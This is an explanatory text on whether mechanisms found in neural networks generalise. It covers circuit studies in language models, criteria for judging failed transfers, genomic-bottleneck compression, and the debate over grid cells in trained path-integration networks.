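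Sun tested the model Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, sorted by how many digits each number had, from one to eight. With a rank correlation of 0.6 as the cutoff, the circuits formed about five families. Problems with the longer number first fell into a different family from those with it second. Swapping the two numbers also changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases, which wouldn't happen if the model added by one general method. The number of families means little by itself, because a cutoff of 0.4 gives a single family and most of the splits occur between 0.58 and 0.79. The agreement between circuits and accuracy is better evidence, although it is only a correlation.

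A change of circuit isn't always a fault. Sun also tested phi-1.5 on logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not", "True" and "False", adding parentheses never changes the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40%. If the expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer. The model again used different circuits, but its accuracy remained stable.

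#### Copying a false statement or recalling a fact

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". The researchers identified two attention heads in GPT-2 small that favour the fact by suppressing the copied word. When they multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. According to *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), a similar change also raised the share to about 50% in Pythia-6.9B, a larger model.

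In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results in both models. They first had to correct the dataset. It was meant to contain only facts that the model gets right when the prompt has no false statement, but GPT-2 small got just 5,179 of the 10,000 right. They then varied the prompts and applied the same change to the same two heads.

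| Prompt | Factual answers before | Factual answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| Begins with "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| Begins with "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| Asks a question instead of repeating the sentence | 49.8% | 94.0% |

The size of the effect varied considerably with the first word. Asking a question raised the share of factual answers about as much as changing the heads did, so a large part of the original copying came from the repeated sentence.

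The 94% is misleading because the percentages leave out answers that were neither factual nor copied. Of the 4,329 questions, the number with a factual answer rose from 2,158 to 2,751, while the number with a copied answer fell from 2,171 to 175. The other 1,403 questions received some other answer. The two heads reduce copying, but the model doesn't always recall the fact instead.

The average also hides differences between topics. After the change, factual answers outnumbered copied ones in only three topics: vehicles, computers, and the internet and telecoms. Over half of the prompts are about vehicles or computers, whose product names often contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Dotsinski and colleagues note that topics also differ in wording and difficulty, so product names may not fully explain the differences.

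### Other tasks

Even a circuit that works across many prompts may reveal little about a task if the model uses the same parts for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic, choosing the right name and answering science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the prompts.

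They measured consistency as the average share of a single prompt's selection that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure necessity, they compared disabling the circuit with disabling an equal number of randomly chosen parts of the same types:

necessity = (a_random − a_circuit) / a_intact,

where each a is the model's accuracy after the intervention named, and a_intact is its accuracy without any. They also asked whether a task depends on its own circuit more than on the circuits for other tasks. If d(A, B) is the loss of accuracy on task A when they disable the circuit for task B, then

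specificity gap = d(A, A) − average of d(A, B) over the other tasks.

The researchers did all this twice, once with whole heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with individual neurons, the units inside the MLP blocks. The table gives the results with EAP-IG.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

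Circuits made of heads and blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but disabling another task's circuit does about as much damage as disabling the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur from prompt to prompt. A second search method, RelP, gave similar results, although the specificity gap for heads and blocks rose to 5.4 points.

The circuits made of heads and blocks passed the necessity test on all six tasks except logic. Passing that test therefore doesn't show that a circuit explains how the model does one particular task. Many transistors in the video game processor were likewise essential to all three games. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

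Some of the overlap is unavoidable when the parts are this large. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so the top 10% for one prompt is about 23 parts. With EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up over 90% of the parts in the Gemma models' circuits. Two selections of about 20 blocks from the same 26 must share most of them, whatever the tasks are. This also leaves few blocks outside the circuit to use in a matched random control.

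There were exceptions at both levels. Disabling the parts found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so those parts were quite specific to addition. Disabling the neuron circuit for choosing the right name left accuracy on that task unchanged. Wang and colleagues had traced this behaviour mainly to attention heads. Neuron circuits contain no heads, so the search may have excluded the parts that mattered most.

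Researchers sometimes take shared parts as evidence that a model uses the same algorithm for two tasks. Li and Subramani cite earlier work in which the circuit for choosing names shared 78% of its heads with a circuit for identifying coloured objects. Their own results weaken this inference, because circuits for unrelated tasks also share most of their parts. But they point out that a model may benefit from developing general-purpose parts, for example for retrieving something from earlier in the text, and using them in many tasks. Such parts would help explain a broader capacity than any of the six tasks, but researchers would still have to show which operation they perform.

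### Other models

Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of the model Pythia-14M keep track of noun phrases. If someone retrained the model from a different random start, we would have no reason to expect the same two heads to do this, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Anyone who extends the claim to other models must therefore specify what the models are supposed to share. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five possibilities.

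| What two models could share | What a researcher would find |
|---|---|
| Function | The parts meet the same functional criteria, for example because disabling them changes behaviour in the same way |
| Timing | The parts develop at similar points in training |
| Position | The parts are in the same layer, or equally far through the model |
| Relations | The parts connect to other parts in similar ways |
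| Configuration | The parts have a similar geometry in the model's weights or activity |

Trott thinks two circuits must at least share a function to count as the same, and that the other kinds of similarity add support and help to describe differences.

To try out the scheme, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token. The sample was nine random starts of each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. For each head, the measure was the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it,

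R = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1),

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the previous token, and the sum runs from the second token to the last.

In all four model sizes, heads with a high R appeared at nearly the same point in training, after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. However, curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly even if they rise at somewhat different times. The narrow window in which the heads appeared, roughly steps 512 to 2,000, is therefore better evidence of consistent timing. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more quickly, and their strongest heads reached a higher R.

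The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 from some random starts and in layer 4 from others, and their position varied even more between model sizes. All the networks came from one family and were trained on the same data, so the study can't show whether timing would match in other families. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so it remains unknown whether they share a function.

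Dotsinski and colleagues did test whether the function carried over to a different model family, using Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for the important heads again instead of assuming that they would have the same numbers. They found one head that strongly favoured copying, while support for the facts was spread over several heads. Disabling the copying head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the facts, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

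A mechanism may be easier to match between models of the same family. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a way to learn a mapping from the importance of parts in a small model to that of parts in a larger one. In three pairs of Llama 3 models, the predicted circuits for subtraction were about as faithful as circuits found directly in the larger model. A learned mapping could succeed by fitting the larger model while using little information from the smaller one. Learning it again from shuffled importance scores would help rule this out.

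### How the verdict depends on extraction and comparison

Researchers often judge whether two circuits are the same by how many parts they share. The usual measure is the Jaccard index,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that this measure can depend heavily on how ties are broken. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, and compared an ordinary network with one in which training had kept 75% of the weights at zero. They then measured the average overlap between the ten most connected heads from each network's circuits, but many heads had tied scores. When the program broke ties by choosing the head that came first in its list, the overlap was 0.67, which would suggest a shared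 mechanism. The overlap fell to 0.03 when they broke ties at random, although the circuits and scores were the same.

Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, but a random selection weighted by the same scores gave 0.155, so there was little evidence of sharing at this level either. Even high overlap needs a baseline, because circuits extracted twice from one network overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, while random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Some conclusions did hold up, such as the order of three training conditions by circuit size, which was the same under two versions of the extraction.

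Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the extraction rule, its threshold, how they broke ties, the random baseline and the level at which they compared circuits. Like a stated estimand, these details specify the quantity a claim is about.

Low overlap doesn't establish that two mechanisms differ, because a model may have several circuits that are each sufficient for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this "circuit non-uniqueness", and calls it strong when the circuits share few connections. Li and Subramani's two search methods also found very different circuits of heads and blocks for the same task, with an average overlap of 0.23, whereas the circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

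### Local mechanisms and wrong parts

When a circuit fails to transfer, the mechanism may be specific to the prompts, task or model where it was found, or the method may have found the wrong parts. Two studies tested circuits on the prompts used to find other circuits, which is more informative than comparing lists of parts. They reached different conclusions.

Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the sentence about the store or by making it passive. They found a circuit for each variant and compared related variants in pairs, using three models. Of the 136 pairs, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86 and in neither in 7. They transferred both ways in all 9 pairs for completing a repeated sequence, compared with 3 of the 21 pairs for choosing the right name.

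The clearest evidence for local mechanisms came from prompts that list objects in boxes and ask what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer worsened steadily with the distance between the two positions, a pattern that random errors in the circuit search would be unlikely to produce.

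The 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction are harder to interpret. The circuit for a harder variant may contain everything that an easier variant needs, or the two variants may use partly different mechanisms. The researchers allowed for chance variation between test prompts, but not for differences that would arise from repeating the search. The median overlap of connections was 0.55 for these pairs and 0.54 for those that transferred both ways, so it doesn't help to explain why transfer was one-way.

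Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that the search for circuits can create differences that have no effect on what the circuits do. The models had to continue a sequence of random words that had appeared earlier in the prompt, and the researchers varied only how common the words were. They ran ACDC three times for each of five sets of words in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for rare words were larger. Although the circuits looked specialised, connections found with only one set of words also improved performance on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with words of the same frequency also produced different circuits.

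A test that finds no difference might be insensitive, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. They used ablation to confirm that the rules relied on different parts of the transformers, and their tests detected the difference. In the main experiment, the tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave the same pattern.

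These findings are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, whereas finding the eighth object in a list may take different steps from finding the first. A new prompt that changes what the model has to do is therefore more likely to show that a mechanism is local.

The scoring method can also make transfer look better than it is. Some researchers score a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from the parts it contains, even those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit scored this way may seem to work on new prompts because the test has restored much of the model.

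A more varied set of prompts can also hide local mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as that of the circuit for each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 55% came only from the box circuit, 15% only from the addition circuit and 28% from both. The mixed circuit covers both tasks largely because it combines two mechanisms.

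Searching again for a circuit in the setting where the first one failed can help to distinguish the two readings. For the sentences that name Mary twice, the new search recovered the same heads, which suggests that the scoring procedure was responsible for the failure. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits transferred in neither direction, it found circuits that worked on their own variant's prompts but failed on the other's, which supports the reading that the mechanisms are local.

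The failure in Llama 3.1 8B remains unexplained, because the new search found no small group of heads with a large effect. The model may spread the work over many heads, or the search may have missed some that matter. The search method reads a prediction from each layer as if that layer were the last. This can be unreliable in larger models, and here it detected almost nothing in the first 15 layers. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest repeating the search with a version that adjusts for each layer, or with an automated circuit search.

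## What to conclude when a mechanism fails in a new setting

Whether the original claim holds for Llama 3.1 8B depends on why the search found no small group of important heads. Many failures are ambiguous in this way, so researchers need to find the cause before they change the claim.

### Five possible reasons for a failure

Suppose researchers predicted that the edge filters would add at least 2 points of accuracy on drawings, but the filters add only 0.3. The table lists five possible reasons for the shortfall, in the order to check them.

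| Possible reason | Evidence for it | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The test could not have shown the effect | The control is near perfect or at chance, or the interval for the gain includes the predicted effect | It stays as it was, untested in this setting |
| The mechanism was absent or inactive | Direct measurement finds little or no sign of it | Its claimed effect remains untested here, but the claim can't say that the system uses it here |
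| Another mechanism masked it | Blocking the other mechanism makes the effect appear | It no longer says that the system needs this mechanism |
| A third factor decides when it works | Changing that factor alone switches the effect on and off | It gains a condition |
| The capacity is really several | Different groups of tasks depend on different mechanisms | It covers one group, and the others need their own explanations |

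The mechanism may still work as claimed if the test was insensitive, or if the mechanism was absent or masked in the new setting. These explanations are also convenient excuses, so each needs its own evidence. If the researchers find no evidence for any of the five reasons, the failure counts against the claim, and they should report it as an exception they can't explain.

Besides looking for floor and ceiling effects, researchers can check the test with a *positive control*, a change already known to help, such as doubling the number of training images. If the control doesn't raise accuracy on the drawings either, the test is probably too insensitive to be evidence against the filters.

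The researchers can check whether the filters were active by recording their responses, since filters tuned to broad edges might hardly respond to thin pen lines. If a mechanism has to develop during training, they need to check that it did. If it didn't and the system performs well anyway, they can conclude that the system doesn't need it in that setting.

Masking could occur if the control network learned its own edge filters from the drawings. Both networks would then have the mechanism, so comparing them would show no gain. Preventing the control from learning such filters should make the gain appear. In a removal experiment, a backup usually causes the masking, as with GPT-2's backup heads, so researchers have to disable the backup too.

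If thin lines are the third factor, thickening the lines in the same drawings should produce the gain. If it does, the claim would cover only images with outlines above a stated width.

Two mechanisms with opposite patterns, each helping with the task that the other doesn't, are more convincing evidence that a capacity is really several. The horizontal and top-down connections showed this in the two grouping tasks. A single mechanism that helps with photographs but not with drawings isn't enough, because one task may simply be easier. Similarly, training first on blurred images helped with faces but not with objects. Without a mechanism that does the reverse, this is weak evidence that the two are separate capacities.

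Successes need the same checks. Someone who looks for flaws only in failed tests will keep all the lucky results.

### A failure that researchers blamed on simple datasets

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, noted that the human genome holds about 10⁹ bits of information, but listing every connection in the cortex would take at least 10¹⁵. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain. They modelled such rules with small networks that take the labels of two units in a larger network and output the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the large network on a task and training the small ones to reproduce its connections.

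Small networks with 1,973 parameters generated a network with 636,010 parameters for classifying handwritten digits. The larger network labelled 94% of digits correctly before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. Shuvaev and colleagues expected this compression to keep the most general features, which should help a network learn related tasks. But a network that started with the compressed wiring learned to classify images of clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started with random wiring.

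They suggested that both datasets, and the network itself, were too simple to require general features of images. If so, transfer should work with a harder problem and a deeper network. They tested this next by compressing a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and using it as a starting point for learning to read house numbers in photographs. Training time fell from about 20 passes through the data to one.

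As a positive control, they also copied the CIFAR-10 network without compression. This sped up learning by the same amount, so the test could detect transfer. Compression therefore gave no extra speed when they transferred all nine layers, although it stored the useful wiring in 92 times fewer parameters. It gave an advantage when they transferred only the earliest layers. With the first layer alone, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

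The result for the last two layers suggests another explanation for the failure with clothing. The digit network has only two layers of connections, so it may have had no early layers of the kind that transfer. The failure would then be due to the network's depth rather than the simplicity of the datasets. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the dataset and the network changed together. Testing a deep network on digits and clothing, and a shallow one on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, would do so.

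Shuvaev and colleagues also found that compression helped on a very different task, in which a simulated cheetah learns to run. Networks trained without compression often learned odd ways to move, such as sliding on the cheetah's back, while compressed networks ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, both did badly at first, but the compressed networks adapted much faster. The general idea therefore still holds despite the failure with clothing, but the claim should specify the networks and layers for which compression helped.

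### When narrowing a claim is legitimate

Researchers can always restrict a claim to the settings they tested, but they then no longer claim to explain the whole capacity. A narrower claim needs more support if it still covers untested settings, as "edge filters help except where lines are thin" does.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such changes. A research programme is progressive if the changes to its theories predict new facts and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only accommodate facts already known. For example, when Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted position. Some astronomers later explained the unexpected motion of Mercury in the same way, but nobody ever found the planet they proposed. The two explanations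 seemed equally reasonable until astronomers searched for the planets.

It is reasonable to guess that the filters fail on drawings because the lines are thin. To support this claim, the researchers need to define "thin" without looking at where the filters work, then predict the results in new settings. For example, the filters should fail on photographs of wire fences and help on drawings in thick marker. If each prediction had an even chance of being right by luck, five in a row would be right about 3% of the time.

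If the predictions fail and the researchers add another exception, for example for low contrast, they are only narrowing the claim to exclude the failure. Each such exception doesn't help anyone predict the next result. Readers can see this happening only if the researchers report the original claim and its failures alongside the narrower version.

### Grid cells and networks that track their position

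Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that exchanges signals with the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places as an animal moves around, and these places form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Lattices in the same module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, and spacing differs between modules. Neuroscientists have long linked grid cells to *path integration*, keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements.

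Several groups trained recurrent networks on path integration and reported that some units developed grid-like patterns. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, concluded that hexagonal grids arise in such networks if the units' activity can't be negative. If so, the demands of path integration might explain why the brain has grid cells. The proposed mechanism is a way of training, and it is meant to explain the grid pattern. The title of *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) makes a broader claim, but hexagonal grids appeared in the paper's path-integration experiments only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each adjustment during training.

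#### The 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to track a simulated animal's position from its velocity in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. Most tracked it to within 10 cm. Although the researchers concentrated on designs similar to those that had produced grids before, few networks had even one unit with a high score for hexagonal symmetry.

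Whether grids appeared depended on how the network had to output the position. They didn't appear when the output was a pair of coordinates, or when it was the activity of simulated place cells (neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular locations) with a single bell-shaped peak. They appeared when each simulated place cell had a peak surrounded by a ring of reduced activity, but only for certain sizes of peak and ring.

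The reason is that the ring favours patterns that repeat. In one dimension, the output shape contains waves of frequency k with a strength proportional to

F(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²k²/2),

where α_E and σ_E are the height and width of the peak, and α_I and σ_I are the corresponding values for the wider, negative part that forms the ring. Without the ring, α_I is zero and F is largest at k = 0, which means no repetition. If α_I σ_I³ is greater than α_E σ_E³, F is largest at some frequency above zero, which sets the spacing of the pattern. In two dimensions, waves of that frequency running in three evenly spaced directions add up to a hexagonal lattice.

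The researchers' choice of output therefore largely determined the pattern. It also set the grid's spacing, and the networks developed only one module. Real place cells have no such ring, and they vary in width and number of peaks. When Schaeffer and colleagues added this variety to the simulated cells, the networks tracked position just as well, but the grids disappeared.

Sorscher and colleagues also treat the ring as essential. In their experiments, three kinds of network learned square lattices without it. With the ring, the networks learned irregular patterns, which became hexagonal when the researchers also ruled out negative values. One of the three kinds doesn't perform path integration, so path integration can't explain why the pattern is hexagonal.

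Their theory predicts which sizes of peak and ring should produce grids. Schaeffer and colleagues found no grids outside the predicted range, as expected. They trained 1,086 networks inside the range, and only one had grid scores as high as those of networks trained with the output code from earlier studies. Two more networks that differed from it only in their random start did poorly. The theory therefore identified a necessary but not sufficient condition for grids.

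#### The reply and the response to it

The researchers who proposed the theory published a reply about when and why grid cells appear. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) respond to it in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. By their account, the reply took the criticism to be about fine-tuning and argued that the theory already covered the negative results. It also presented grids as robust to the width of the peak, based on widths from 11 to 13 cm, while the 2022 experiments had covered 8 to 20 cm. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated those experiments with networks as large as those in the reply, grids again appeared at only some widths.

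The reply also came with code that produced lattices from single-peaked place cells. These lattices were square and depended on randomly silencing half of the units in one layer during training. Silencing fewer units, or none, made the lattices disappear without affecting how well the networks tracked position.

Schaeffer and colleagues used two controls in a further test of single-peaked cells. As a negative control, they scored smoothed random noise, which can look grid-like by chance, and the noise generally scored higher than the trained networks. As a positive control, they trained networks with a well-chosen peak and ring, which did develop grids. The test could detect grids and the networks had learned path integration, so the negative results were not due to an insensitive test or a failure to learn the task.

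The shape of the output remains as a third factor, so the narrower claim is that networks trained on path integration can develop hexagonal grids when their outputs have a suitable peak and ring. This is reasonable for networks but doesn't explain grid cells in animals, whose place cells lack the ring. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) concludes that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

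#### Splitting the grid pattern into several features

Dorrell and Whittington (2026) are more optimistic about path integration in their more recent review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They point out that sensitivity to parameters doesn't rule out this explanation, since the brain could have the right values. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem. But they argue that path integration explains a different feature of grid cells, the alignment of the lattices within a module.

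Models that only encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal lattices, but with orientations that fall into two groups 30 degrees apart. Adding path integration aligns the lattices. If all the lattices in a module are shifted copies of one another, the cell that is active now and the animal's next step determine which cell should be active next, wherever the animal is. Getting several modules also requires a nonlinear readout of position, which can use combinations of cells.

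Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, had already stated such constraints explicitly. They required that

g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x),

where g(x) is the activity of all the cells at position x, and T(Δx) is a matrix that depends on the step Δx but not on the position. They also required activity to be non-negative and limited in size, and different positions to have clearly different patterns. Together, these constraints produced several modules of roughly hexagonal grid cells, without any simulated place cells as targets.

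They also predicted that modules should lie at small angles to one another. Dorrell and Whittington report that this matches measurements, including some from 2025. Agreement with measurements made after the prediction is the kind of support Lakatos asked for. However, Dorrell is an author of both papers, and no model yet reproduces all the main features of grid cells. The missing feature is a type of grid cell that also responds to the direction the animal is facing.

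A network may have grid-like units without using them for path integration. Dorrell and Whittington describe trained networks that can track position without their grid-like units because they rely on other units, which respond in parallel bands. In mice, by contrast, disrupting grid cells while leaving other position-sensitive cells intact impaired path integration. Grid cells may therefore be important for path integration in the brain even though some networks don't need them.

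In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) also looked for conditions under which grids appear. They built a network in which the units' combined activity always lies on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, as it does in a real module. Individual units had hexagonal patterns only when the torus was of intermediate size. The patterns were diffuse with a small torus and closer to square with a large one. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the torus as a more invariant consequence of the task than the hexagonal pattern, and leave open what makes the pattern hexagonal.

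In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), Wang, Morris and colleagues trained networks to predict what a simulated animal would sense next, without giving them any information about position. The networks developed both grid-like and place-like units. Across 1,000 training configurations, place-like units appeared in almost all of them, but grid-like units appeared mainly when there was more noise, and not when much of the sensory input was missing.

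Wang and colleagues also required each unit to be either excitatory or inhibitory, as most real neurons are. Removing this requirement cut the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3. But ten random starts with the requirement gave an average of 30, with a standard deviation of 19, so a single network with 3 would not be far outside the normal variation. Training several networks without the requirement would show more clearly whether it matters. The threshold for counting a unit as grid-like was 0.3 for these counts and 0.1 for the 1,000 configurations, compared with 0.8 in the 2022 study, so these results don't show that grids appear more readily than in that study.

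### What a local mechanism can explain

A mechanism doesn't have to work everywhere to explain something, as the gas pedal on a flat road illustrates. Researchers could take the one successful network out of the 1,086 and find out what its grid-like units do. If disabling them ruined the network's ability to track position, that would partly explain how the network works, whatever happened in the other 1,085.

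A local explanation would not account for why training on path integration produces grid-like units, because the same training usually didn't produce them. To explain why it did in one network, researchers would need to find out what was different about that network. A local explanation also needs a description of where it applies. If that description is only "the settings where the mechanism works", researchers can't use it to predict whether the effect will appear in the next setting.

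Several local mechanisms may together explain a capacity. A language model might use one circuit to find the first object in a list and another to find the eighth. To explain how it finds objects in general, researchers would have to show that the circuits cover the whole range of positions and identify what determines which circuit the model uses. A shared component might select the circuit, or the prompt itself might activate only one of them. Without knowing how the circuit is selected, researchers could explain the model's answers about the first and eighth objects but could not predict how it would handle the fifth.
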